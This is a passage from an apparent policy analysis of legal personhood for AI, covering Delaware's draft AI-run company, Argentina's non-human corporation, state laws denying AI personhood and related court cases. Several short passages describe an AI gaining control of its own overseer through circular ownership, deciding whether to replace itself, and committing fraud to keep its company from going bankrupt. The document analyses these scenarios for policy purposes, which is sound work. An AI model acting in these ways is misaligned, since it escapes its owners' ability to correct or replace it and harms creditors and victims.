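The draft does not limit which state laws an applicant may ask to have waived. Criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply, however, and an agency could veto a waiver of any rule it enforces. Read literally, the draft would let a corporation ask for a waiver of the rule that its directors be human. The committee would have good reason to refuse, but the draft does not require it to.

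Two definitions let an AI agent serve as a manager, and only in one kind of company. The first defines an AI agent as software that makes its own decisions in pursuit of set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The second includes such an agent in the word "person" when that word refers to a manager. The definitions do not make AI systems legal persons in general.

That post would also be closed to humans. If the agent stopped working, the member would have to run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days, and a court could dissolve an AIC that had gone 30 days without an agent. Delaware's eligibility rules would then exclude AI systems from a company's board and people from an AIC's management.

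The member could replace or retrain the agent, read every company record and dissolve the company at any time. The AIC would have legal standing, but section 81-702 of the draft allows only the member to start a case in its name. Supporters of the plan have described this differently. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", and Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that agents might file lawsuits.

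### Could an AIC have no human owner?

The draft defines a member as an individual, meaning "a living human being", or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. During the trial, only entities may apply, and the applicant has to become the member. A human could therefore own an AIC directly only after the trial ended, and only if the legislature made the new form permanent.

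The draft blocks both versions of Shawn Bayern's plan for an LLC with no human members. An AIC whose member left without a successor would dissolve, and its operating agreement could not change that. Two AICs could not own each other, because "An AIC may not be the member of an AIC."

That sentence does not cover an ordinary LLC placed between two AICs, or between an AIC and itself. A founder could try the following:

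1. The founder sets up an LLC, which obtains permission to form an AIC and becomes its member.
2. The AIC buys the founder's entire interest in the LLC.
3. The LLC now owns the AIC, and the AIC owns the LLC.

In this arrangement, no AIC is a member of an AIC. The LLC also seems to meet the Delaware Code's requirement that an LLC have "1 or more members", because the AIC is its member. If the LLC had no separate manager, the AIC would run it, and the AI agent runs the AIC. The agent would then hold the powers that were supposed to restrain it, including the power to decide whether to replace itself.

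I would not expect this to survive the trial.

The committee could make human ownership a condition of approval, and the secretary of state could order an AIC dissolved for acting against public policy. The purchase would also have to fit the AIC's stated purpose and leave it with enough capital, and a court might treat the arrangement as a sham. But Patibanda-Sanchez has told the AI Commission that the aim is to move AICs "out of the sandbox" and into permanent law if the trial goes well. If the committee's supervision ended then, the statute's wording would matter much more. Requiring every chain of owners to end with a human, and checking this the way Seaford planned to check its voting companies, would close the gap.

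Under the draft, every AIC has a human *member representative*, whom the member designates to act for it. The AIC must give this person's name and contact details to its registered agent, the firm that receives legal papers for it. The representative would receive those papers and could not object to being sued in Delaware over the AIC's business.

This ensures that there is someone to notify, but it doesn't put a human in charge. The representative need not own anything, understand the business or exercise independent judgment, and the draft doesn't limit how many AICs one person may represent. In the circular arrangement, the representative would act for an LLC that the AI agent controlled, and the agent could presumably replace a representative who refused an instruction. The representative's formal authority would be useful mainly if a court or regulator ordered them to use it.

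### The dispute over liability

Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that banning AI-run businesses would fail because the activity would move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court could reach. They would rather give such businesses a legal identity, so that injured parties have someone to sue and officials have records to inspect. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for companies to take part, so both authors have a stake in the plan. Delaware also has a stake, because company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would add to that revenue.

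An injured party can already sue an ordinary LLC that uses an AI agent, so the AIC's more useful additions are its rules on evidence and money. The AI agent would have to record every action it took. A court would presume that the agent knew whatever it could work out from its training and intended any consequence a careful person would have foreseen, so a victim of fraud would not have to prove what happened inside a neural network.

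The member would also have to keep the AIC *adequately capitalised*. Among other things, the company's assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets. The draft leaves that minimum to the secretary of state. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC with $400,000 of liabilities would need more than $500,000 of assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or similar assets.

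In return, the member would generally not be liable for the AIC's debts. The member would lose this protection by using the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or by letting it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. The draft's definition of wilful lawbreaking includes cases where the member should have known that the conduct was illegal.

Critics disagree about whether this shield is too strong or too weak. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called it too generous and poorly justified (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). Ann Lipton, a company-law scholar, has questioned whether it would protect owners as intended (Jenkins, *Alternative Entities*, 2026).

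The text partly supports Lipton's doubt. Suppose an AIC with $600,000 of assets loses a lawsuit for $10 million. It no longer has adequate capital, and the draft obliges the member to contribute whatever is needed to restore it. A creditor may enforce that obligation, so on this reading the member has to pay the $10 million. But the drafters or a court will have to reconcile this with another section, under which merely being the member does not make it liable for the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise".

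Even if the creditor won, the member might have no money. During the trial, every member would be an entity, which normally shields its owners, so an injured person would face two layers of limited liability before reaching a human. The applicant must show that it has enough capital when it applies, but the draft sets no continuing capital test.

The people with least protection would be those who never chose to deal with an AIC. A cyclist hit by an AIC's delivery van, for example, would have received none of the disclosures and would depend on whatever money the company had. The draft also allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, a term that excludes individuals. Read literally, this would rule out businesses with human customers, such as Andon Market, the San Francisco shop Quinn describes, where an AI agent called Luna sets prices and hires staff. The drafters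 may not have meant this, since they also require AICs to tell counterparties how to make consumer complaints.

James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, raised the liability question in a letter to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026. According to TechSpot, Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and on the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states do on AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Meyer had been enthusiastic in April, replying "On it!" when the investor Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency.

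Comer's request for documents highlights a weakness in the plan, its limited transparency. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise to test AI commerce "in daylight", but the draft exempts the records companies submit from Delaware's freedom of information law and requires committee members to keep them confidential. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but interim reports would be optional, so legislators might have to decide whether to extend the programme before the public had seen any results.

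### Argentina's non-human corporation

President Javier Milei presented Argentina's version in a signed article in the *Financial Times*. AI agents or robots would run the company. People could hold shares in it, but it would need no human shareholder, owner or director.

The company itself would be liable for its debts. In *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente Javier Milei, 2026), an official statement of 18 June, Milei says creditors could claim against the company's assets and the law could dissolve it. It would also face the same penalties as a company whose human managers had broken the law. Shareholders of ordinary companies are not usually liable for company debts either, so creditors would lose less than it might seem. The larger loss is that a court would have no director to fine, ban or imprison.

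Removing the owners also changes where the profits go. An AIC's profits belong to its member and, unless someone builds a loop, eventually to people. A non-human corporation with no human shareholders could reinvest all its earnings indefinitely. If such companies grew faster than the rest of the economy, humans' share of resources would fall even if nobody became poorer. Beren Millidge's calculation models this process.

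Milei wrote the June statement in reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari. According to Milei, Harari thinks companies run by AI would be riskier than those run by humans because AI is especially good at finding loopholes, cannot be imprisoned, and would regard bankruptcy as death and do anything to avoid it. As a warning, Harari cites the example of the Dutch East India Company, whose forces burned the town of Jayakarta, now Jakarta, in 1619.

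Milei answers that greater risk makes legal personhood more necessary, since victims need assets to claim against. He points out that human managers exploit loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron, the American energy firm that collapsed in an accounting scandal. He also sees a contradiction in Harari's argument, because if an AI fears bankruptcy as humans fear death, it has more to lose than a human executive who risks prison and should be more careful to obey the law.

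The contradiction is not as clear as Milei suggests. Suppose a company will go bankrupt tomorrow unless it hides a debt, and has a 30 percent chance of being caught if it does. An AI that cared only about the company's survival would commit the fraud, because a 70 percent chance of survival is better than none. A human manager might be tempted too, but could go to prison, and that threat remains even when the company has nothing left to lose. Bankruptcy might not even be like death for the AI, since the same model could go on running a thousand other companies.

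Milei has a stronger reply about the Dutch East India Company. The company could govern territory, raise armies and make treaties because the Dutch state had given it those powers, which ordinary companies lack. But the merchants behind it had great influence over the government that granted its charter. Kulveit and colleagues worry that economic power can become political power in this way, and a law separating companies from governments works only as long as companies cannot change it.

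Milei also expects AI to make firms smaller and more numerous by lowering the cost of starting one, and he thinks this would work against concentrated power. He may be right about the size of firms, but ten million small companies without human owners could together hold as much of the economy as ten large ones, leaving humans with the same share. When he claims that an economy of haves and have-nots would "grind to a halt" for lack of demand, he assumes that the demand has to come from people. Companies already buy a great deal from one another, and AI-run companies could buy chips, electricity and data centres without selling anything to a human.

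### Many companies with little money

Milei's main argument depends on the company having enough assets to pay its victims. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank gives reasons to doubt that it would have enough. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) sets out his argument that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them, each with very little capital.

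In an invented example, a firm runs 50 delivery robots. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that one of them causes an accident with $5 million of harm. A safety upgrade that would prevent these accidents costs $100,000 a year.

| How the firm organises the robots | Capital per company | Owner's loss in an accident | Owner's expected loss per year | Harm left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company with 50 robots | $5 million | $5 million | $500,000 | None |
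| Ten companies with 5 robots each | $500,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 | $4.5 million |
| Fifty companies with 1 robot each | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $4.9 million |

The firm has put up $5 million of capital in every case. The upgrade is well worth its price to the owner of one company, but an owner with fifty companies saves money by skipping it, and the victims then bear 98 percent of the harm. Requiring at least five robots per company hardly helps, because the owner's expected loss is still only half the price of the upgrade. Zucca likewise finds that entities combining a few units keep most of the liability shield.

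Zucca also argues that many entities may run on the same model, so a single defect could make them all fail together. If all 50 robots crashed on the same day, the harm would be $250 million, and the available capital would still be $5 million. Merging the companies would not help here. The model's developer is best placed to prevent such a failure, but under current rules it bears only a small part of the cost.

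Zucca argues that the developer would take enough care only if it had to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using the model cannot pay. In the example, that unpaid loss is $245 million. He compares this with securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells them to investors. Regulators require the lender to keep at least 5 percent of the risk, which would be about $12 million of the $245 million. His proposal therefore goes far beyond existing practice, although the 5 percent rule serves a different purpose.

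Capital rules could also miss the worst failures. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5 percent standard, which requires a firm to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. That standard would not cover a shared defect with a 1 in 250 chance of causing disaster each year. In the example, that defect would do $1 million of harm a year on average, but the rule would give nobody a reason to prevent it.

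Zucca does not reject limited liability for AI entities in every case. He would add up the liability of all entities under common control, make developers pay for harm caused by defects in their models, and require them to hold capital for it. Regulators would judge capital rules by whether they encourage care as well as whether they keep firms solvent.

Delaware's draft does none of these things explicitly, although the trial would make splitting difficult. Each new use of AI needs its own application, and the committee could refuse a firm that asked for 50 AICs where one would do. Officials would also have some discretion under the capital test, which requires enough money for the specific business. Without the committee, the main cost of splitting would be the annual tax. For 50 AICs that would be $50,000 a year, which is little compared with the nearly $5 million of liability avoided.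 Delaware would also have a reason to tolerate splitting, because it would collect more tax from 50 companies than from one.

### Which positions stay human

The Delaware draft removes humans from daily management but keeps them in several positions around it:

| Position | Who could hold it under the Delaware draft |
|---|---|
| Manager | Only an AI agent |
| Member (owner) | A human or a Delaware entity, but only an entity during the trial |
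| Member representative | Only a human |
| Contact person for the regulator | Only a human |
| Registered agent | A person or firm with a human officer or manager generally present at its office |

The owner's position matters most because the owner can dismiss the AI agent, yet the owner need not be human. The posts reserved for humans mostly involve receiving messages. An AIC owned by an ordinary corporation would have at least one human director above it, but one owned by an LLC might not. The member would owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care, as a director does to a company. The draft does not state equivalent duties for the AI manager, though it calls the manager an agent of the company, and courts normally expect loyalty from agents.

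Argentina's proposal goes further by making both human directors and human owners optional. In a company with neither, nobody inside would have the right to switch the AI off or replace it, so control would depend entirely on courts and regulators. Delaware's plan keeps a check inside the company as well as a public one, so a careless regulator would be less dangerous there.

Neither bill gives an AI system a vote, a seat in parliament or a judgeship. Delaware's could still indirectly affect voting, because an AIC, as a company, might qualify to vote in Fenwick Island.

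Milei's reply to Harari also touches on public office. He recalls a story from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* in which voters suspect that a candidate is a machine, and summarises its conclusion as "Why not try with the robot politician?", since the robot is honest and never tires. Later in the statement, however, he says he worries less about companies than about states, because only governments hold a monopoly of power and companies have to compete. That is a good reason to treat companies and governments differently. A state can dissolve an AI-run company that behaves badly, but if AI systems held the offices that make and enforce the law, no higher authority could remove them.

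## State laws that deny AI legal personhood

Four American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems, and AI Frontiers counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022. The main purpose of the laws is to stop judges and officials from recognising AI systems as persons in future. They took no rights away from any existing system. The nearest thing to an AI person so far is Sophia, a robot that supposedly became a Saudi citizen in 2017. Liebman, in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), considers this a likely publicity stunt.

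### From Idaho to Tennessee

Idaho passed the first law denying AI legal personhood in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, but the law was aimed mainly at animals and nature. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told a Senate committee that the farming industry had raised the issue because it feared farm animals might gain rights. As an example of the danger from AI, she cited a planned brothel in Texas whose robots were supposedly about to receive workers' rights. Liebman calls the sponsors' stories apocryphal. The first draft denied personhood to all "animals" and "inanimate objects", which could have included humans and companies, and Nichols replaced it within a week.

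Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". It also preserves the status of towns, corporations and other entities that Idaho recognised before July 2022. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5.

North Dakota changed its legal definition of a "person" through the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023). The bill defines a person as an individual, an organisation or a government body, and adds that the term "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". It passed the House 85–5 and the Senate 47–0, and became law on 12 April 2023, according to BillTrack50 (2023). An earlier draft would also have denied personhood to corporations,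 except those that already had it.

Utah's 2024 law has the broadest wording. Under Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence or ten other categories, including weather and "an astronomical object". Governmental entities include courts, agencies, local councils and the legislature. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other kind of person, so the ban covers the limited personhood of a company as well as the fuller personhood of a human. Much of the debate was about the Great Salt Lake, because campaigners wanted it to have legal rights. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports that the bill passed 58–11 in the House and 19–6 in the Senate.

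Tennessee's law, passed in April 2026, is the first of the four to deal only with machines. Under the final wording, given in LegiList's *SB 837* (2025), "person" in the state code does not include "artificial intelligence, a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware ...". The Senate approved the bill 26–6 and the House 93–2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records that the bill became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April.

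The Tennessee bill originally also defined a "natural person" as a living member of the human species, but the Senate removed that definition. Removing it probably matters little for roles reserved for humans, since a system that is not a person would not be a natural person either. A bigger limitation is that the law does not directly forbid anything. Tennessee House Republicans cited robot chief executives as a reason for the bill, but the final text affects such executives only where another Tennessee law requires an executive to be a "person".

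Support for these laws seems to have become less partisan as they have come to focus on AI. By Liebman's count, Democrats cast 34 of the 39 votes against the laws in Idaho and Utah. But in March 2026, Oklahoma's House passed a similar AI bill 94 to 2. In Kentucky, Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, is proposing a law that would also prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

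### Prohibitions, definitions and bans on particular roles

Only two of the four laws, Idaho's and Utah's, prohibit anyone from granting AI legal personhood, although AI Frontiers describes all four as bans. Liebman points out that North Dakota's law only defines a word for interpreting other statutes, and Tennessee's takes the same form.

North Dakota's definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires or unless otherwise defined", as Counsel Stack reproduces them. A later statute could therefore count an AI agent as a person for one purpose, as Delaware's draft does for company managers, without changing the general definition. A North Dakota judge might also decide that the code's definition does not settle questions of judge-made law. Utah's direct order to its courts leaves judges much less room to do that.

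Defining "person" to exclude AI can also exempt it from duties, because legal prohibitions usually apply to a "person". Under a statute that bars any person from selling insurance without a licence, a program that sells insurance does not itself break the law. Prosecutors would have to find a human or company responsible for the program, much as anyone applying British law has to look for someone behind an AI that tells a company's directors what to do.

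Several bills go further than the four laws. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law, void any marriage to one, and deny that an AI system can own property. It would also ban AI officers, directors and managers. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* has nearly the same provisions. Another bill in that chamber, *HB 2286*, only denies personhood, and its list of things that cannot be legal persons closely follows Utah's. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, Washington and South Carolina also have bills with that list.

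| Law or bill | Status and votes | Personhood | Declares AI non-sentient | Expressly bars AI from company posts and ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 720 | Law, 2022; House 50–17, Senate 30–5 | Prohibits granting it | No | No |
| North Dakota HB 1361 | Law, 2023; House 85–5, Senate 47–0 | Excludes AI from the definition of "person" | No | No |
| Utah HB 249 | Law, 2024; House 58–11, Senate 19–6 | Prohibits granting or recognising it | No | No |
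| Tennessee SB 837 | Law, 2026; House 93–2, Senate 26–6 | Excludes AI from the definition of "person" | No | No |
| Ohio HB 469 | Bill | Prohibits granting it | Yes | Yes |
| Missouri HB 1769 | Bill | Prohibits granting or recognising it | Yes | Yes |
| Missouri HB 2286 | Bill | Prohibits granting or recognising it | No | No |

Declaring AI systems non-sentient does not help protect human power. A company is a legal person although nobody thinks it is conscious, so a legislature can deny AI systems personhood without deciding whether they feel pain. If an AI system did feel pain, an Ohio court asked to protect it would have to start from the statute's declaration that AI systems are not sentient.

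In 2026, Delaware adopted a narrower rule that bars non-humans from being licensed as nurses or doctors. Because the rule covers eligibility for particular jobs, it would still apply if the state later recognised some AI systems as persons. A general law denying AI personhood would have to be changed before the state could do that, and any protection that depended on that law would end.

### How a company gets round the laws

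None of the four laws takes personhood away from companies. North Dakota's definition of a person includes organisations, which include LLCs. Tennessee's bill as introduced stated that "person" includes a corporation (LegiPlex reproduces the text), and the shorter final version does not change that.

If an AI system ran a warehouse business in Salt Lake City through an LLC, the LLC would own the building, sign the leases and be able to sue a tenant who stopped paying. A Utah court hearing such a suit would have no reason to ask whether the AI is a person, because the landlord would be the LLC. If the LLC's human owner never interfered, the AI would have the practical use of most of the property and contract rights that Utah's law denies it. AI Frontiers notes that the exclusion laws do not address whether non-persons may run corporations.

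In Idaho, Senator Michelle Stennett asked Nichols why companies should be persons if other non-humans could not be, and Nichols replied only that the bill would not affect companies. In Utah, Senator Michael Kennedy said that companies do not have legal personhood, although they do under Utah's code.

Companies formed elsewhere can probably use the same route. North Dakota's list of organisations includes "foreign" ones, which in American law covers those from other states, and ends with "any legal or commercial entity". If Delaware created the AIC, North Dakota would probably have to treat an AIC as a person even though only an AI agent could manage it. Idaho's law is less clear, because its saving clause protects only entities that the state recognised before July 2022. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban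 conflicts with the personhood of companies that operate through AI.

The Ohio bill would close part of the gap by voiding an AI system's appointment as a manager, but a human manager who approved everything the system recommended would still comply. The bill also requires the "owner" of an AI system to supervise it, and defines owners to include corporations. An AI could therefore run, in practice, the same company that legally owns it and has a duty to supervise it.

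Both the Ohio bill and Missouri's HB 1769 would let courts hold the people or parent companies behind an AI business liable in some cases. In Ohio, an injured person would have to show one of three things: that someone deliberately gave a subsidiary too little money to pay for harm, that a corporate structure hid or deflected responsibility, or that a parent controlled the AI's decisions while using layers of companies to avoid liability. This could help people harmed by a firm that put each of its 50 delivery robots in a separate company, but they would need evidence of the firm's intent. The rule could not help people harmed by a company with no person or parent company behind it.

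### The case for denying personhood

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) give the fullest recent defence of exclusion in *The Rights Monster*. Anthony Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The title echoes the "utility monster", a thought experiment about a being that gets so much pleasure from resources that maximising total happiness would mean giving it everything. Hoel and Aguirre see a similar danger with rights, because they think almost any right granted to AI systems would lead to more, until humans had lost power.

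They first consider whether AI could deserve rights as humans do. Their argument has three steps:

1. An entity deserves human-like rights only if it has a unified conscious experience that lasts over time and can be pleasant or painful.
2. The design of current neural networks makes it unlikely that they are conscious.
3. Even if they were, they would have the wrong kind of consciousness, because frontier systems are more like a swarm than a single lasting self.

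The second step is the most likely to become outdated. Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, agrees that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But Rost also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance of AI having inner experience within ten years. Hoel and Aguirre do not rule out artificial consciousness either. The swarm argument would still hold if AI were found to be conscious, but it would not apply to a system that ran as one continuous individual, such as Emma, Bradley and Saad's imagined brain emulation.

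The argument against giving AI company-like rights is that juristic personhood for AI, including companies made up only of machines, would start a slide towards human disempowerment. This argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious, but it does require each right to make the next one easier to get. Property rights could do this if AI-run companies spent their money on lobbying, or if governments came to depend on taxes from those companies.

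The history of ordinary companies gives mixed support to the idea that legal personhood leads to voting rights. American companies have had constitutional rights since the nineteenth century and still cannot vote for a president or governor. But Newark and Fenwick Island did give them local votes, and defenders of Fenwick Island's policy argue that entities that pay taxes should have a say. Ordinary companies also have human owners who can vote themselves. A company with no human owners would have no voters to represent it, so it might press harder for a vote of its own.

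AI Frontiers accepts that an AI could use property, contracts and companies to gather wealth and political power, but argues that a sufficiently powerful AI might do so without any legal status. An exclusion law therefore cannot be the only safeguard. It is still useful because an AI that acquires money by hacking has to hide it, while courts and police would protect money that it owned lawfully.

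Besides exclusion, Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons control AI systems, that AI systems be registered, and that humans be able to read AI decisions in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. Requiring control by a natural person would deal with the Salt Lake City warehouse better than Utah's law does, because an LLC that the AI itself runs could not count as the AI's controller.

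A requirement of this kind could still produce controllers in name only, like the member representative in Delaware's draft, who may do little more than receive legal papers. To prevent this, a statute would have to define control. It might require that the person can stop the system and change its goals without its agreement, has enough time and information to do so, and is responsible for only a limited number of systems. The last condition would be expensive, because much of the profit from AI agents comes from running thousands of them with very few people.

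Their most unusual recommendation is to build "qualiaphobic" networks, which would have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If this worked, humans could keep every reserved role without wronging anyone. But developers would need to know which designs produce consciousness, and scientists disagree about that.

### Would property make AI keep the law?

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three scholars who proposed human-owned companies run by AI, think that some legal rights could make advanced AI safer. According to AI Frontiers, they believe AI systems that could own property and make contracts would be easier to hold accountable. An AI agent needs money, computing power or other resources to pursue its goals. If it can lawfully hold those resources, a court can threaten to take them away. The threat can work even if the agent is not conscious, just as fines can deter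 companies.

An invented example shows the logic. An AI agent could gain $2 million by fraud, with a 30 percent chance that a court would catch it and take everything it had. An agent with no property expects to gain

0.7 × $2 million = $1.4 million.

An agent with $10 million of lawful savings has the same expected gain but also expects to lose 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million, so it does better by staying honest.

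By the same calculation, deterring a $20 million fraud at those odds would take savings of about $47 million. The threat therefore works best against AI agents that are already rich, but the richer they are, the smaller humans' share of resources becomes. The threat also fails if the agent can move its savings beyond the court's reach, or if its only goal is one that other copies of the same model will go on pursuing.

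Supporters of exclusion can reply that the law should punish the humans and companies responsible for the AI. The Ohio bill does this by holding the owner or user responsible for any harm. AI Frontiers argues that this may become difficult as agents grow more independent, because a victim might be unable to show that any particular human was careless. One solution is *strict liability*, under which an owner pays for harm even if they were not careless. AI Frontiers accepts that this may be enough for today's language models.

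Strict liability still needs an owner who can pay, so the disagreement is partly about whether AI agents with no responsible owner will exist regardless of the law. If they will, giving them property they could lose might be useful, but the argument for AI property is much weaker if registration and control by natural persons can prevent such agents. AI Frontiers does not claim to know how AI agents would respond to legal incentives and wants small-scale trials. Companies run by AI could soon provide some evidence, but a trial in which humans can dismiss the agent at any time would reveal little about an agent that nobody can dismiss.

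### Are the bans premature?

AI Frontiers and Rost both object to the timing of the exclusion laws more than to their immediate effect. AI systems have no rights now, so a ban achieves little, but it will still be in force when AI is very different, and by then it may be hard to repeal. Rost complains that none of the laws has an expiry date, provides for scientific review, or distinguishes today's systems from later ones.

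Rost compares these laws to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, in which Congress barred America's public health agency from using its funds to promote gun control. The amendment did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for it fell by 96 percent and stayed low for 24 years. Rost fears that regulators could similarly treat the question of AI consciousness as closed. The comparison is not very close, as Rost partly concedes, because the AI laws do not address research funding. It is also a stronger argument against declaring AI non-sentient than against denying it personhood.

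All four laws are ordinary statutes that a legislature can repeal, so the claim that they close the question "permanently" is too strong. Granting AI systems personhood by mistake could be harder to reverse, because systems that had received property would have money to spend on keeping it, and many people might by then depend on the businesses they ran. Anyone unsure whether it is worse to wrongly deny personhood or to wrongly grant it therefore has some reason to begin with the ban.

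That reason is weaker if the ban causes harm in the meantime. AI Frontiers raises the concern that AI agents with no lawful way to pursue their goals would have less reason to cooperate with humans, and that refusing to recognise a conscious AI might lead to conflict. Neither problem is pressing with chatbots, but both could arise sooner than legislatures expect.

Rost proposes two ways to keep the question open. The first is a sunset clause, under which the ban would expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it. The second is a trigger that would require legislators to review the ban if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the understanding of AI minds had materially changed.

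A trigger for compulsory review is a better choice than a sunset clause for anyone who wants these laws to protect human power. Under a sunset clause, the ban on AI personhood would expire by default, so companies that profit from AI would only have to delay a vote to end it. In ten years they might be rich enough to do that easily. A compulsory review would make legislators look at new evidence while the ban stayed in place.

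### Private rights, political rights and welfare

People in this dispute often discuss "AI rights" as one thing, though they have different rights in mind. Private rights let their holder own property, make contracts and sue, while political rights let their holder vote or hold office. A third group of protections, such as a ban on cruelty, limits what others may do to a being without giving it power over them.

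Salib and Goldstein's argument supports private rights for AI but gives no reason to grant political ones. Their plan with Yonathan Arbel relies on humans keeping the vote. AI Frontiers also distinguishes private from political rights, and suggests that a narrow ban could cover AI access to bank accounts or the stock market instead of AI voting. Hoel and Aguirre are the most restrictive because they expect private rights to lead to political power.

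Welfare protections do not require legal personhood. Utah's exclusion law left its penalties for animal cruelty in place. Kennedy, who supported the Utah bill, suggested that the legislature could also protect the Great Salt Lake's ability to function without calling it a person. If an AI system turned out to be capable of suffering, a state could likewise forbid people to make it suffer while still denying it the right to own property or vote.

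Utah's law denies private and political rights in the same sentence. If Utah later decided to let AI agents own a little property so that courts could fine them, it would have to amend that sentence, and a careless amendment might also weaken the barrier to AI voters or officials. A separate rule that only natural persons may vote or hold office would avoid this problem, because legislators could allow AI agents to own property, or later reverse that decision, without changing the rule.

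## Could a court open these roles to AI?

Courts sometimes grant rights that legislatures have refused, so an AI system, or someone acting for it, might sue for a role that no statute offers it. It could claim to be a natural person with the basic rights of a human being, or a juristic person with the rights that companies already have. Either claim could succeed without opening any reserved role, because legal personhood alone does not qualify anyone to vote or hold office.

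### Company rights and human rights

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) compare the legal personhood of companies and human beings in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* They call companies and other juristic persons "fictional" because the law creates them. A state registers a company, gives it whatever rights seem useful, and can later withdraw those rights or dissolve the company. A human being exists whether or not any state recognizes them, and a birth certificate only records that fact. States may not revoke the basic rights that follow, such as due process and freedom from slavery.

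A practical advantage of company status is that legislators could decide what an AI-related company may own or sign without first settling whether "the AI" is a model, one running copy or a set of servers. But Alexander and colleagues think company status is a poor way to give rights to an AI system itself. If a state registered a company for a robot, the robot would still be an object, with no legal right to control the company. The state could also cancel the company's rights, so they would be useless as a protection against something like enslavement.

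They add that some rights do not suit companies, including the vote, because anyone who controlled several companies would have several votes, like the Newark lawyer with 31 ballots. They also deny that a company can be "upgraded" into a natural person, since the two kinds of personhood have different sources. If they are right, a judge can accept an AI-run company as a juristic person without deciding whether the AI is a natural person. That offers some reassurance to people who share Hoel and Aguirre's fear that each right will lead to the next, although a rich company could still lobby legislators.

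Alexander and colleagues tentatively favour natural personhood for some future AI systems, while treating those of 2025 as objects. Their reason is legal consistency rather than sentience. They argue that if people come to marry robots or leave them money, a law that treats robots as objects will lead to contradictions, as American law did when it treated enslaved people partly as persons and partly as property. Even with natural personhood, an AI system would need a nationality to vote or hold office. Governments usually grant citizenship through an administrative procedure set by statute, not through the courts.

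### The elephant cases

The best evidence on how courts would treat a non-human that claims basic rights comes from cases about elephants. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, asked New York's courts to free Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, through *habeas corpus*, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, refused by five votes to two in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022) (Dhanis and Nerozzi, 2022). The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve proper care, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings (New York Appellate Digest, 2022). It also worried about disrupting farming, medical research and property rights, and thought that any change should come from the legislature.

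Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera dissented. Wilson pointed out that courts had once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people, whom the law of the time did not treat as full persons.

In January 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court voted 6–0 to reject a similar case about five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. It held that the state's habeas statute covers only persons, and so doesn't cover an animal, however sophisticated. Across this case and Happy's, 11 of 13 judges voted against the elephants.

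An AI system might have a stronger case than an elephant in one respect, because it could plausibly carry out legal duties, such as performing a contract. The New York majority said that companies were a bad comparison for Happy because humans act through them and because they have legal duties as well as rights. An AI system would have a weaker case on evidence of feeling, since few people doubt that elephants can suffer. The elephants' lawyers also asked only for a move to a sanctuary, which is a much smaller request than a vote.

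### Thaler's inventor and author cases

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has spent years trying to have his AI systems named as inventors or authors. His cases show how judges decide whether a statute is limited to humans. They didn't test whether an AI system can hold rights, because Thaler wanted to own the resulting patents and copyright himself.

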